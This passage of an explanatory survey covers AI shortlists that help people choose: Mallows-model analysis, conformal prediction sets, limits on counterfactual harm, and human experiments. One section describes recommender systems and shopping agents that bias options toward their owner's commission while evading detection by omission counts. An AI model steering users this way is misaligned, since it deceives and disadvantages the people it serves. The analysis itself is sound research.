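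Song and colleagues suggest that users may sometimes do better with less personalisation, for example by deleting cookies or using a browser's incognito mode. But in the table of six orders, only one of the five misaligned orders beats the aligned one, and the other four leave the person worse off than without the app. If the person got one of the five at random, joint accuracy would average 49%. Someone who turns off personalisation can't choose which misaligned order they get, and the useful one still requires an app that puts their favourite first.

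Two other studies found that aiming an algorithm directly at the person's goal can backfire. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, studied an assistant that suggests a series of actions, each of which the user can accept or reject. Suggesting the best action for the task could leave users worse off than no help, so they propose an assistant that estimates which suggestions the user will accept and what the user will do after rejecting one. They tested it only in a toy environment. *Misaligned by Design* examines classifiers, which engineers often train to reflect the user's priorities by penalising some errors more than others. This can weaken the classifier's incentive to learn to tell cases apart, and it can be better to train without those priorities and adjust the predictions afterwards.

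### One algorithm for many people

An app with millions of users can't put everyone's favourite on the same short list. Song and colleagues model a population of user types, each with its own underlying order and share of the users. They compare uplift for every type with total welfare, the average value users get from their choices, weighted by the size of each type.

Maximizing total welfare can conflict with the uplift requirement. If 99% of users share one order and 1% have a completely different one, the algorithm with the highest total welfare follows the 99%. In a simulation with six items, in which people's orders differed only in the top three, the uplift requirement lowered the best achievable welfare by at most about 0.035, from 0.989 to 0.954. The loss was largest when most people had similar preferences.

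The algorithm with the highest total welfare has no noise. A noisy algorithm shows different shortlists at different times, so its welfare is an average of what each shortlist would achieve, and an algorithm that always shows the best of those shortlists does at least as well. This holds when the designer can choose the order. If the order is fixed and bad, noise can raise welfare. For example, if an algorithm always shows x1 and x2, which only 1% of people value, almost any random variation would make the other 99% better off.

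Noise can also make uplift possible. Song and colleagues prove this with three types of people whose favourites are x1, x2 and x3, and a shortlist of two. A noiseless algorithm always leaves out someone's favourite, and those people have no chance of finding it. With 100 items and people who are nearly guessing, the numbers look like this:

| Algorithm | Fans of x1 | Fans of x2 | Fans of x3 | Average |
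|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Always shows x1 and x2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Noisy, centred on x1, x2, x3 (φ = 0.69) | 37.5% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 27.3% |
| Always shows x1, x2 and x3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The noisy algorithm gives up 6 points of average accuracy so that everyone gains. With a third place on the list, everyone would gain without any loss on average, as the last row shows. By Song and colleagues' Lemma 8, if people value only their favourites, showing exactly the set of everyone's favourites achieves uplift, provided at least one item is nobody's favourite. Showing this set also gives the highest welfare of any noiseless algorithm that achieves uplift. Noise is useful when the list is too short to hold all the favourites.

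They expect a small amount of noise to do little harm, because people who don't like an unusual item will mostly ignore it the few times it appears, while its fans will pick it. They suggest that designers of AI tools raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, when users' opinions differ more. But small amounts of noise produce uplift only for people who do very badly alone. If an item appears on 5% of shortlists, its fans find it at most 5% of the time, which is an improvement only if they would find it less often without help. That may be true of someone looking for an obscure film in a catalogue of thousands, but it isn't true of someone choosing among three routes.

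A type gains only if its favourite is on the shortlist more often than people of that type would find it alone. On a shortlist of two, the items' chances of appearing add up to 200%. If people are right 66.5% of the time alone, four types with different favourites would need chances adding up to more than 266%, so no algorithm can help them all, however it mixes its lists. Three types would need more than 199.6%, so they could all gain only if they almost never missed their favourite when it was on the list.

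### What is hard to compute

Finding the order with the highest total welfare is NP-hard, even when people value only their favourites. Nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every case in a reasonable time as the number of items and types grows. The problem is hard because favourites interfere with one another. If Alice often confuses her favourite with Bob's, putting both on the list helps each of them less. The best list combines popular favourites that their fans don't confuse, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Song and colleagues prove hardness by showing that any method for this problem would also solve a known hard problem, finding a large group of points in a network with no two connected.

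Deciding whether some algorithm can achieve uplift for everyone is also NP-hard. The proof uses types of people who each value two items equally. A shortlist must include at least one of the two for every type, and choosing such a list is another classic network problem, vertex cover. Checking whether a given algorithm achieves uplift is easy when it shows only a few items, because there are few enough possible shortlists to check them all.

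Song and colleagues wrote the welfare problem in a standard form that existing optimisation software can solve, and the slowest case, with 20 items and 720 types of people, took only about 170 seconds. A designer is likely to have more trouble getting the information the calculation requires, which is every type's preferences and how common each type is. Song and colleagues acknowledge that designers almost never know this.

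### The sushi study

Song and colleagues tested the theory on real preferences, using a Japanese dataset from 2003 in which about 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They kept five kinds and looked for a fixed menu of three. Preferences varied widely. Only 126 people (2.5%) shared the most common of the 120 possible rankings, and it took the 33 most common to cover half the sample. Each person's favourite scored 4 points, the next 3, and so on down to 0.

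One study compared a menu that maximised the total score, a menu that maximised the number of people who did better with it than without it, and a menu of the top three items in the most common ranking. The menu with the highest total score helped far fewer people than the other two at most levels of accuracy. The menu based on the most common ranking did fairly well on both total score and number of people helped. Across all three menus, the share of people who gained stayed between roughly 20% and 70%.

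They also found that beyond a certain level of accuracy, fewer people gained from a fixed menu as people became more accurate. They conclude that a fixed menu benefits more people when judgments are noisier. This makes sense because a person who can reliably find their favourite alone can only lose from a menu that omits it.

However, the Mallows model doesn't produce such a decline over the range in Song and colleagues' plot, if the accuracy shown there is φ. At the lowest level plotted, 0.625, a person choosing alone from all five kinds already averages 3.08 points, more than the 3 points they would get from always having their second favourite. At every level plotted, therefore, anyone whose favourite is off the menu loses and anyone whose favourite is on it gains, so for a given menu the share who gain should stay constant.

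One possible explanation is rounding. At the highest level, φ = 20, a person alone makes a mistake about twice in a billion choices, and the gain from a menu can be too small for a computer's arithmetic to register. Rounding would also explain why the total score of the menu chosen to help the most people fell at high accuracy, even though more accurate people should score higher on any fixed menu. The decline in the number of people who gain is real at accuracies below the plotted range, where people do badly enough alone to benefit from a menu without their favourite. But it is probably weak evidence about people who are right most of the time.

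Song and colleagues discuss two limits of their study. The data can't separate a person's true taste from errors in reporting it, so they treated every reported ranking as correct. They then simulated mistakes by adding random errors, which could be quite different from the errors people actually make when they order sushi.

The study also treats everyone as equally choosy, because a favourite has the same value for every person, and so does a second choice. But someone who eats only one kind of sushi gets nothing from a menu without it, while someone who likes three kinds equally loses nothing if one is missing. A menu that serves choosy people first could have a higher total value than any of the three menus in the study.

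### Shortlists that serve the algorithm's owner

The algorithms so far have ranked options differently from the user, but nobody chose those rankings to take advantage of the user. The company behind a shortlist may have its own interests. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020) notes that providers may balance value to consumers against their own profit, and that some systems filter out options entirely. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) describes recommender systems that build pricing and profit into their recommendations.

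The three-route example shows how far a company could pursue its own interests without making users worse off. Suppose a navigation company earns a commission whenever a driver takes x2, perhaps because the route passes a sponsor's restaurant. Drivers have φ = 1, and when choosing alone they take x2 24.5% of the time. If the company cared only about the commission, it would always show x2 and x3. Drivers would then take x2 73.1% of the time and never find x1, and they would probably notice and leave.

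Suppose drivers keep using the app as long as they find x1 at least as often as they would alone. The company's best plan is to show x1 and x2 in 91% of cases and x2 and x3 in the other 9%. Drivers then find x1 66.5% of the time, the same as without the app, and take x2 31.1% of the time. The company removes x1 exactly as often as an honest app with φ = 1 would by mistake, so counting omissions wouldn't expose it. A comparison with an honest app would, because drivers using one would find x1 69.3% of the time. A test that only requires the shortlist to do no harm therefore lets the company keep the benefit that the shortlist could have given the user.

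Economists have long studied how to deal with a self-interested adviser. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) surveys models in which an agent sees the value of every option and proposes one, and a principal, who knows only how the values are distributed, accepts or rejects it. The principal can't pay the agent for good proposals, but can announce in advance which proposals are acceptable.

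Suppose a platform proposes one of three films, each worth anything from 0 to 10 points to a viewer with equal probability. The platform picks the film it earns most from, and its earnings are unrelated to the viewer's tastes. A viewer who accepts anything gets 5 points on average. If the viewer accepts only films worth at least 4.6, the platform has to pick from those, and the viewer's average rises to 6.6, even though the viewer gets nothing when no film qualifies. A viewer who could see every film's value and choose the best would average 7.5.

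Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg proved in 2018 that a rule of this kind can always get the principal at least half of what they would get by seeing everything. Suppose the bar is set so that at least one option clears it half the time. Whenever one does, the principal gets at least the value of the bar. When only one option clears the bar, the agent has nothing else to propose, so the principal also gets that option's full excess over the bar. For any given option, the others all fail at least half the time, so the principal gets at least half of the average excess over the bar. Together, these amounts are at least half the average value of the best option. If all the options have the same distribution of values, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

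These guarantees require that the principal can check what the proposed option is worth, whereas the person in the shortlist model sees values only through noise. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) relaxes the requirement by letting the principal pay to check. Hajiaghayi and Shin explain that the agent may then misreport an option if a check is unlikely, and that no rule guarantees any fixed share of the ideal result.

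*Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (2025) includes a version with the roles reversed, in which the principal draws up the shortlist and a biased agent picks from it. The agent sees each option's value, adds a bias known to the principal, and picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a shopping agent can buy product A, which is worth 8 or 4 to the user with equal probability, or product B, which is always worth 5 but earns the agent a commission worth 3.5 points. The agent always buys B, and the user gets 5. If the user rules out B, the agent buys A, and the user gets 6 on average. Finding the best set to allow is NP-hard in general, but Hajiaghayi and Shin cite a simple method that guarantees at least a third of the best achievable value.

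Competition among agents helps more. If several agents each propose an option and only the winner gets anything, an agent that proposes a poor option risks losing. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that when the agents have similar options to draw on, the principal's share of the ideal result approaches 100% as the number of agents grows. *ALIGN* (2026) applies this model to language-model agents that propose answers to a question, each seeking to have its own answer chosen.

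*Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) considers a retailer that knows more about its products than its customers do and commits in advance to the recommendation rule that benefits it most. The customers know the rule and respond to it sensibly, so they can discount recommendations from a seller they know to be biased. This doesn't protect someone choosing from a binding shortlist, because they can't choose an option that the company has left out.

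## How many options to show, case by case

So far the program has shown the same number of options for every case, easy or hard. Suppose there are three possible diagnoses, and the program follows the Mallows model with φ = 3 for half of the patients (the easy ones) and φ = 1 for the other half. The doctor has φ = 1 for everyone. If the program always shows one diagnosis, that diagnosis is right for 80.8% of patients. If it always shows two, the doctor picks the right one for 71.4%, and if it shows all three, for 66.5%. But if it shows one diagnosis for easy patients and two for hard ones, the doctor and the program together are right for 82.2%, which is better than showing the same number for everyone.

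To do this, the program has to identify which patients are easy for it. Many classifiers (programs that assign a case to one of several labels) give each label a confidence between 0 and 1, and the confidences for one case add up to 1. A clear photograph of a dog might get 0.96 for "dog", while a blurred one might get 0.35 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog". Researchers call a shortlist whose length depends on these numbers a prediction set.

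### Conformal prediction

The simplest rule would show every label whose confidence is above some cut-off, such as 0.1. But confidence numbers are often unreliable. A classifier could give 0.9 to labels that turn out to be right only 70% of the time, so a designer can't read the coverage off the cut-off. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, finds the cut-off from past cases instead:

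1. Collect m cases with known answers that the classifier didn't see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score, which is 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the right label. A score near 1 means that the classifier almost ruled out the right answer.
3. Choose an error level α, the share of new cases in which the list may leave out the right label. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
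4. For a new case, score every label in the same way and show those that score at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are nine calibration photographs of animals, with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55, 0.78, 0.88 and 0.97. With α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.88. The program then shows every label with a confidence of at least 0.12. Here are its confidence numbers for two new photographs:

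| Label | Easy image | Hard image |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Dog | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Fox | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Bear | 0 | 0.13 |
| Wolf | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Deer | 0 | 0.02 |

The easy image gets one label, dog. The hard image gets four: cat, dog, fox and bear. The hard image gets five labels at α = 0.1 and two at α = 0.3, while the easy image still gets one. At α = 0.4 the hard image gets none, because no label's confidence reaches 0.45. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let the person choose from all the labels when the list is empty.

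The coverage is at least 1 − α. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its true label's score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions among them. In eight of those positions it is at or below the eighth-lowest old score, so the list contains the right label 80% of the time. This holds even if the classifier is poor, though the lists will be longer.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of calibration cases, and coverage from a particular set can fall short. With nine cases and α = 0.2, actual coverage varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 12 points. With 1,200 cases and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is less than one point. The guarantee also averages over new cases, so a program could cover nearly all the easy images and far fewer of the hard ones. And it fails if the new cases differ from the calibration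 cases, as they might if a hospital starts to treat a different group of patients.

### Trading coverage against ease of choice

In the example with easy and hard patients, the program's first, second and third choices are right 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2% of the time for easy patients, and 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time for hard ones. If the program uses these probabilities as its confidence numbers, lowering the cut-off lengthens the lists for hard patients first. The last column gives the counterfactual harm, the losses from lists that leave out x1.

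| Diagnoses shown (easy / hard) | Coverage | Doctor picks x1 when it is listed | Joint accuracy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 80.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| 1 / 2 | 93.0% | 88.3% | 82.2% | 4.6% |
| 1 / 3 | 97.5% | 82.8% | 80.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 / 3 | 99.9% | 70.1% | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 / 3 | 100% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 0% |

Joint accuracy rises and then falls as coverage grows. With many calibration cases, a designer who asks for 90% coverage gets the second row, which has the highest joint accuracy. Actual coverage in that row is above 90% because there are only six different confidence numbers. A designer who asks for 99% gets the fourth row, where accuracy is 12 points lower. Statisticians often choose 95% or 99% by convention, but those levels aren't necessarily good for the person choosing from the list.

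The best error level depends on how well the person chooses. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) simulates two extremes. An expert verifier always recognises the right label when it is on the list, like a plant lover who can't name a species unaided but can compare the plant with photographs of each candidate. The verifier's accuracy equals coverage, so a longer list never lowers it. A random guesser picks any label on the list with equal probability, so accuracy is coverage divided by the length of the list.

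If the confidence numbers for the hard image are accurate, a verifier is right 35% of the time with one label, 60% with two, 80% with three and 93% with four. A guesser is right 35%, 30%, 27% and 23% of the time. Each added label is less likely to be right than those already on the list, so it lowers the guesser's average. If we ignore effort, a guesser should therefore see only the program's first choice and a verifier should see every label. Ding and colleagues note that effort matters, because even a verifier has to search through the list.

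In data from Pl@ntNet, an app that identifies plants from photographs, standard conformal lists with 90% coverage overall contained 1.57 species on average. But for 421 of the 1,081 species, mostly rare ones, the lists contained the right answer less than half the time. With a separate threshold for each species, no species fell below 50%, but the average list grew to 780 species. The lists grew this long because setting a threshold at 90% coverage takes at least nine calibration photographs of a species, and a species with fewer has to go on every list.

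A verifier with unlimited patience would do well with such lists, but a guesser given a list of 780 species would be right about once in 780 tries. Ding and colleagues propose dividing the classifier's confidence in each species by how common the species is, which makes rare species more likely to appear. The lists then averaged 2.57 species, and the number of species below 50% fell to 180. In their simulations, these lists worked well for verifiers, guessers and mixtures of the two, although the mixtures are only a rough model of people.

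### Estimating how people choose

A designer needs to estimate how people choose, because most are neither verifiers nor guessers. Straitouri and colleagues do this by applying the logit rule to a confusion matrix, a table of how often people working alone give each answer for each correct label.

Their method searches for the best α like this:

1. List the possible thresholds. With m calibration cases there are only m, because the threshold is always one of the m scores.
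2. For each threshold, build the lists for a separate set of cases with known answers. Give a case 0 if its list leaves out the right label, and otherwise the logit rule's probability that the person picks it.
3. Average these values, which gives the estimated joint accuracy for that threshold.
4. Choose the threshold with the highest estimate.

The paper proves that the chosen threshold is close to the best one. With 1,200 cases, the formula guarantees with 95% probability that joint accuracy is within 13 percentage points of the best, and in the paper's simulations the shortfall was much smaller. But the proof covers only errors from having a limited number of cases. If people don't follow the logit rule, the estimates may be wrong however many cases there are. Choosing α after looking at the calibration cases breaks the simple version of the coverage guarantee, so the paper relies on a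 version that holds for every α.

With ten labels, they simulated experts and classifiers of different accuracies. The cells show the joint accuracy:

| Expert alone | Classifier 30% | Classifier 50% | Classifier 70% | Classifier 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 58% | 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 70% | 72% | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The expert and the classifier together are at least as accurate as the better of the two in every cell, even when one is three times as accurate as the other. With a fixed list of two, such a large gap ruled out complementarity. Here the designer can shorten the lists until the classifier nearly decides alone, or lengthen them until the expert does, so a well-chosen α should never leave the pair much worse than its better member.

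The size of the gains is less certain. Two parties who are each right half the time reach 68% together, a gain of 18 points, but equally accurate parties gained only about 5 points in the Mallows model with ten options and a fixed list of two. Part of the difference probably arises because the simulated experts spread their mistakes almost evenly over the nine wrong labels, so they had no common mistake that the program also tended to keep on the list.

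They also ran the method on a public set of 10,000 photographs with ten possible labels, each photograph labelled by about 50 people. People alone were right 94.7% of the time and the best classifier 96.4%. The estimated joint accuracy was 98.0% with the best fixed list length and 99.0% with prediction sets, whose length varies, so varying the length halved the estimated error rate. These gains also come from simulation, since nobody in the study chose from a list.

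### Learning the error level from people's answers

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez do without a model of the person. Their program tries a threshold on each new case, checks whether the person was right, and gradually settles on the threshold that works best. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Trying a bad threshold loses some accuracy, and the total loss compared with using the best threshold from the start is called regret.

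A standard method, successive elimination, tries every threshold in turn and keeps a running average and a margin of error for each. It drops a threshold once its average plus its margin is below another's average minus that one's margin. With 120 calibration cases there are 120 thresholds, so trying each once takes 120 cases.

One answer can reveal much more than that, because the lists are nested. A stricter threshold only removes labels from the end of the list. Take the hard image again and suppose the right label is fox, which comes third. The possible lists have one to six labels, and the person sees the one with four (cat, dog, fox and bear):

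- If the person picks fox, they would also have picked it from the list of three. They would have been wrong with one or two labels, because fox isn't on those lists. Only the lists of five and six remain unknown.
- If the person picks something else, they would also have been wrong with five or six labels, and they would have been wrong with one or two because fox isn't there. Only the list of three remains unknown.

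Inferring from one list how a person would have done with another relies on counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption that removing wrong options never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. The program always tries the middle threshold among those still unknown, so each answer settles at least about half of them. It therefore needs about 7 cases instead of 120 to learn something about every threshold. The guaranteed limit on regret grows with the square root of log m instead of the square root of m, where m is the number of thresholds. For 120 thresholds, this makes the limit about five times lower, ignoring constants.

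The speed depends on counterfactual monotonicity. If people violate it, some of the inferences are wrong and distort the averages, so the program may drop a good threshold and use a worse one for later lists. In a sensitivity analysis, the method's performance declined gradually as people violated monotonicity more often. The program also needs the right answer after each case, which a hospital may learn only months later or never. It finds one threshold for everybody, although a more skilled doctor would do better with longer lists. In a study of such lists with 2,751 participants, the method found a better α than the logit method had.

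### Whether conformal sets are the best sets

A conformal set always contains the labels the classifier is most confident in, so it never includes the third-ranked label without the second. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best list sometimes skips a label and includes a lower-ranked one.

Suppose a patient has disease A with a probability of 40%, B with 35% and C with 25%, and the program's confidence numbers match these probabilities exactly. Without the program, if the patient has A, the doctor picks each disease a third of the time. If the patient has B or C, the doctor picks the correct disease 60% of the time and A the other 40%.

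| List | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A, B | 41% |
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, C | 60% |

A conformal program can produce only the first three lists, so it can't do better than 49%, the accuracy of the doctor alone. The best list leaves out A, the likeliest disease. Its coverage is only 60%, but the doctor's mistake with B and C is to diagnose them as A, and without that option the doctor always gets them right. The list harms patients who have A. The doctor alone would diagnose a third of them correctly, and with the list diagnoses none. Overall, the list helps 24% of patients and harms 13%.

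Finding the best list is NP-hard. The proof turns a known hard problem, finding a group of k people in a network who all know one another, into a shortlist problem. Each person becomes a label, all labels are equally likely to be right, and the expert confuses two labels only if the people they represent don't know each other. With n people, an accuracy of k/n is then possible only if such a group exists.

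Even getting close to the best list is hard. With n labels, showing only the most likely one is always at least 1/n as accurate as showing the best list, because the most likely label is right at least 1/n of the time. De Toni and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee a substantially better fraction, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard all turn out to be easy. This matters in practice only when there are many labels. With 16 labels, a computer can check all 65,535 possible lists.

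For larger problems they propose a greedy method. To estimate the accuracy of a list, it multiplies the classifier's confidence in each listed label by the logit probability that the expert would pick that label if it were right, and adds up the results. Then it works in rounds:

1. In round k, consider only the k labels with the highest confidence and start with an empty list.
2. Add whichever label gives the highest estimated accuracy, and repeat until all k are on the list.
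3. After the last round, show the best list found at any point.

Each round ends with the full list of the top k labels, which is what a conformal program would show. The greedy list therefore has at least as high an estimated accuracy as any conformal list that ranks labels in the same order. In experiments, the greedy method did as well as checking every list, but it isn't guaranteed to, and it fails on the example with three diseases. Disease A has the highest accuracy of any single label, so the method adds A first in every round and never considers B and C without it. It shows all three diseases, with an accuracy of 49%.

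On noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, the greedy method improved only slightly on conformal sets. For the noisiest images, simulated people were right 60.3% of the time on their own, 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 87.4% with the greedy sets. For the least noisy images, the greedy and the best conformal sets tied at 95.7%. The greedy method had an advantage in these tests because the simulated people followed exactly the logit rule it assumes. On artificial data, its sets were larger on average than the conformal sets, but they contained the most tempting wrong label only one-third to one-half as often.

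### Limiting the harm

A designer who maximises accuracy accepts some harm in exchange for larger gains. Straitouri and colleagues, in their paper on counterfactual harm, let the designer limit that harm. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, a list harms a person only when they would have been right alone and the list leaves out the right label. The designer can count such cases from people's unaided answers and the classifier's confidence numbers, without giving anyone a shortlist.

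With n calibration cases, the method accepts a threshold only if

(number of harmed cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, a confidence cut-off passes if it harms at most four of them. With a limit of 1%, it can't harm any. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next case, which the designer hasn't seen, and makes the method cautious when there are few cases. Lowering the cut-off never increases the harm, so if one cut-off passes, every lower one does too.

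The table of easy and hard patients shows how much accuracy can fall under a strict limit on harm. A limit of 5% allows the most accurate design, which harms 4.6% of patients and is right for 82.2%. A limit of 1% allows only lists of at least two diagnoses for easy patients and all three for hard ones. This reduces harm by 4.5 points but also reduces joint accuracy by 12.2 points. Straitouri and colleagues found that the most accurate thresholds for their noisy photographs also broke a limit of 1%.

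Whether to accept this tradeoff depends on whether causing a mistake is worse than failing to prevent one. The principle "first, do no harm" supports limiting the mistakes the program causes, and so might a court that holds a hospital responsible for misdiagnoses its software caused. But a patient whose disease is missed is equally ill either way, and someone who counts only correct diagnoses has no reason to want a limit. Straitouri and colleagues' measure of harm counts every wrong answer as equally bad, and its average could stay low while one group of patients bears most of the harm.

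If only interventional monotonicity holds, meaning that smaller lists help on average, the harm can be bounded but not calculated exactly. Someone who would have been right alone could then choose wrongly even when the list includes the right label. The share of people who do so can't exceed the share who are wrong with the right label listed, which is at most the share who would have been wrong alone in the same cases. In the three-option example with both parties at φ = 1, the harm is between 6.0% and 36.5%. The method can still limit the upper bound, but Straitouri and colleagues report that the range is often wide.

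### Several experts and several rounds

When several experts see the same list, they can vote on the answer. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, propose choosing whose votes to count for each case. The experts first answer without the list. The program uses each expert's record to estimate how likely each listed label is to be right, given that expert's answer. It converts these probabilities to odds, multiplies each label's odds across experts, and takes the label with the highest product as a provisional answer.

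It then keeps only the experts whose first answers are on the list and give the provisional answer a probability above 0.5. If three experts' answers give it probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the odds are 9, 1.5 and 0.67. Dropping the third expert raises the product of the odds from 9 to 13.5. The remaining experts choose from the list, and the majority usually decides.

In simulations with real people's labels, this method did better than picking experts at random. The theoretical case is weaker because the proof that the list helps assumes that experts err independently and that α = 0, meaning the list never omits the right label. A real classifier can often guarantee that only by showing nearly every label. The method also favours experts who agree with the provisional answer, so it could discard the one expert who has noticed that the others are wrong.

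In conversation with a chatbot, a person can respond to a list and get a new one. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a procedure in which the person proposes a few possible answers, the AI replies with its own list, and they continue until the person stops. The person can choose an answer that isn't on the AI's list. The AI uses one threshold for including answers the person proposed and another for including answers they didn't. A lenient threshold for the person's own answers helps keep correct ones on the list, and a lenient threshold for the others helps the person find correct answers they missed.

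Ordinary calibration doesn't work here, because the AI's lists change what the person proposes next. The procedure instead adjusts the thresholds after each problem, once the right answer is known. Suppose the limit on dropping the person's right answer is 5% and the step size is 0.1. Each time the AI makes this mistake, the threshold for the person's labels rises by 0.095, which makes future lists longer. Each time it doesn't, the threshold falls by 0.005. The rises and falls cancel out when the AI makes the mistake once in 20 problems. After 1,000 problems, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most 6.1%, however the person behaves.

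In a simulation of medical diagnosis, one language model played a doctor who knew a patient's age, sex and first symptoms, and another played an assistant with other evidence. The simulated doctor abandoned more correct diagnoses when the researchers allowed the assistant to drop more right answers, and corrected more mistakes when they required it to recover more of the missed ones.

The guarantee covers only what appears on the AI's lists, not how long they are, so an AI with poor information could meet both limits by listing almost everything. Such a list could still help a person who verifies well, but not one who guesses.

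## Experiments with people

In the model, a person ranks the options privately and picks the highest-ranked one on the shortlist. If they may also choose something outside the shortlist, the model predicts that the list has no effect, because they pick their favourite whether or not the program lists it. An optional list can change people's answers only if they take it as evidence about which answer is right. A list they have to choose from can help even people who don't know whether to trust the program.

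### Labelling photographs from a binding list

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez asked 2,751 people to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as cat, boat and clock. The photographs had enough artificial noise that people recognised many but not all of them. Participants came from Prolific, a recruitment website for paid studies, and earned £9 an hour. Working alone, they were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the classifier that drew up the lists.

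For each of 1,200 photographs, the researchers worked out every list that a conformal program could produce with this classifier and 120 calibration photographs. They turned each combination of photograph and list into a multiple-choice question, which made 19,200 questions, an average of 16 per photograph. Participants gave 194,407 answers, or about ten per question. Because the answers covered every possible list, the researchers could work out afterwards how accurate people were at any cut-off, instead of choosing one in advance.

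Beating the classifier was much harder than beating people alone. If the lists contain the right label 95% of the time, people have to pick it from more than 80% of the lists that contain it to improve on their own accuracy of 76.0%, and from more than 89% to improve on the classifier's 84.8%. In a later paper, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) count these lists among the systems that achieve complementarity.

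De Toni and colleagues used photographs with the same amount of noise to simulate people who follow the logit rule exactly. These simulated people were right 77.1% of the time alone and 91.9% with the best conformal lists, while the classifier was right 85.7% of the time. Real people may not do so well, because they don't follow the rule exactly.

### Do shorter lists help people choose?

The experiment also tested interventional monotonicity, the premise that people find the right answer more often on a smaller list that still contains it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez sorted the photographs into five groups by how often people got them right, then compared accuracy across list lengths within each group, using only lists that contained the right label. People did better with shorter lists in the three harder groups and were almost always right at any length in the easier two. The researchers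 ran the same comparison separately for the more accurate and less accurate halves of the participants.

This is good evidence for the premise on average, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers had too few answers per combination to check individual photographs, so shorter lists might still make people less accurate on some of them. The comparison also slightly favours short lists. A list of two contains the right label only if the classifier ranked that label first or second, whereas a list of all 16 always contains it. The short lists in the comparison therefore come more often from photographs that were easy for the classifier, and those may have been easier for people too. Grouping the photographs by difficulty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

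Only indirect evidence supports counterfactual monotonicity, the stronger premise about what the same person would have done with a different list. The researchers replayed the answers through several algorithms that search for the best cut-off. Some of these used one answer to infer how the person would have done with other lists, which is valid only if the premise holds. These algorithms lost less accuracy while searching than those that didn't rely on the premise. If the premise were badly wrong, the inferences should have made the search worse.

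The researchers also broke monotonicity on purpose, by shuffling right and wrong answers among the lists that contained the right label. When they did this for every photograph, the better of their two algorithms still found a cut-off with accuracy only 3.8% below that of the best cut-off.

### Binding against optional lists

In another version of the photograph experiment, participants could choose "Other" and pick a label that wasn't on the list, though the instructions encouraged them to stay with the list. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the list, at every cut-off that gave competitive accuracy. Accuracy in the two versions converged only when the cut-off was so strict that many lists were empty, because people chose from all 16 labels in both versions when the list was empty.

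The result may seem odd, since an optional list lets people correct the program when it leaves out the right answer. But it also lets them abandon a list that contains the right answer. Call the chance that someone finds the right answer when the list omits it the rescue rate. Call the drop in accuracy on lists that do contain the right answer, compared with a binding list, the distraction cost. The optional list is better only if

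(1 − coverage) × rescue rate > coverage × distraction cost.

Suppose distraction lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points. The table shows how often people would have to correct the program's mistakes for an optional list to be better.

| Coverage | Rescue rate needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | impossible (above 100%) |
| 95% | 38% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 70% | 5% |

When a program's shortlist rarely omits the right answer, people have few chances to correct it by choosing a label outside the list, and many chances to make a mistake by doing so. They are also likely to correct only a small share of the omissions, because a program tends to leave out the right label on photographs that are hard for everyone.

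Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result by comparing two kinds of cases with optional lists. People found a right label missing from the list in consistently fewer cases than they chose a wrong label when the list contained the right one. This comparison overstates the harm of making the list optional, because some of the wrong labels will have been on the list, and a binding list would also have allowed them. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence, and people were more accurate with the binding list there too.

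De Toni and colleagues give the same reason for designing binding lists. With an optional list, good performance depends on people learning when to choose an answer outside it. Participants in the photograph study gave only about 71 answers each, so they had little chance to learn this. A radiologist who used the same program for years might learn which of its lists to distrust, but nobody in this experiment had that much experience.

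### A wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested binding lists on a series of decisions, rather than a single choice of label, using a computer game about fighting a forest fire. They recruited 1,600 people through Prolific to play ten games each and doubled the pay of the top 10%.

The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. A healthy tile has between one and nine trees. On each turn, each burning neighbour sets it alight with a probability of one tenth per tree, so a tile with five trees and two burning neighbours has a 75% chance of catching fire. A burning tile burns out by itself after three turns. On each turn the player puts out one burning tile, which then counts as burnt. The final score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is out.

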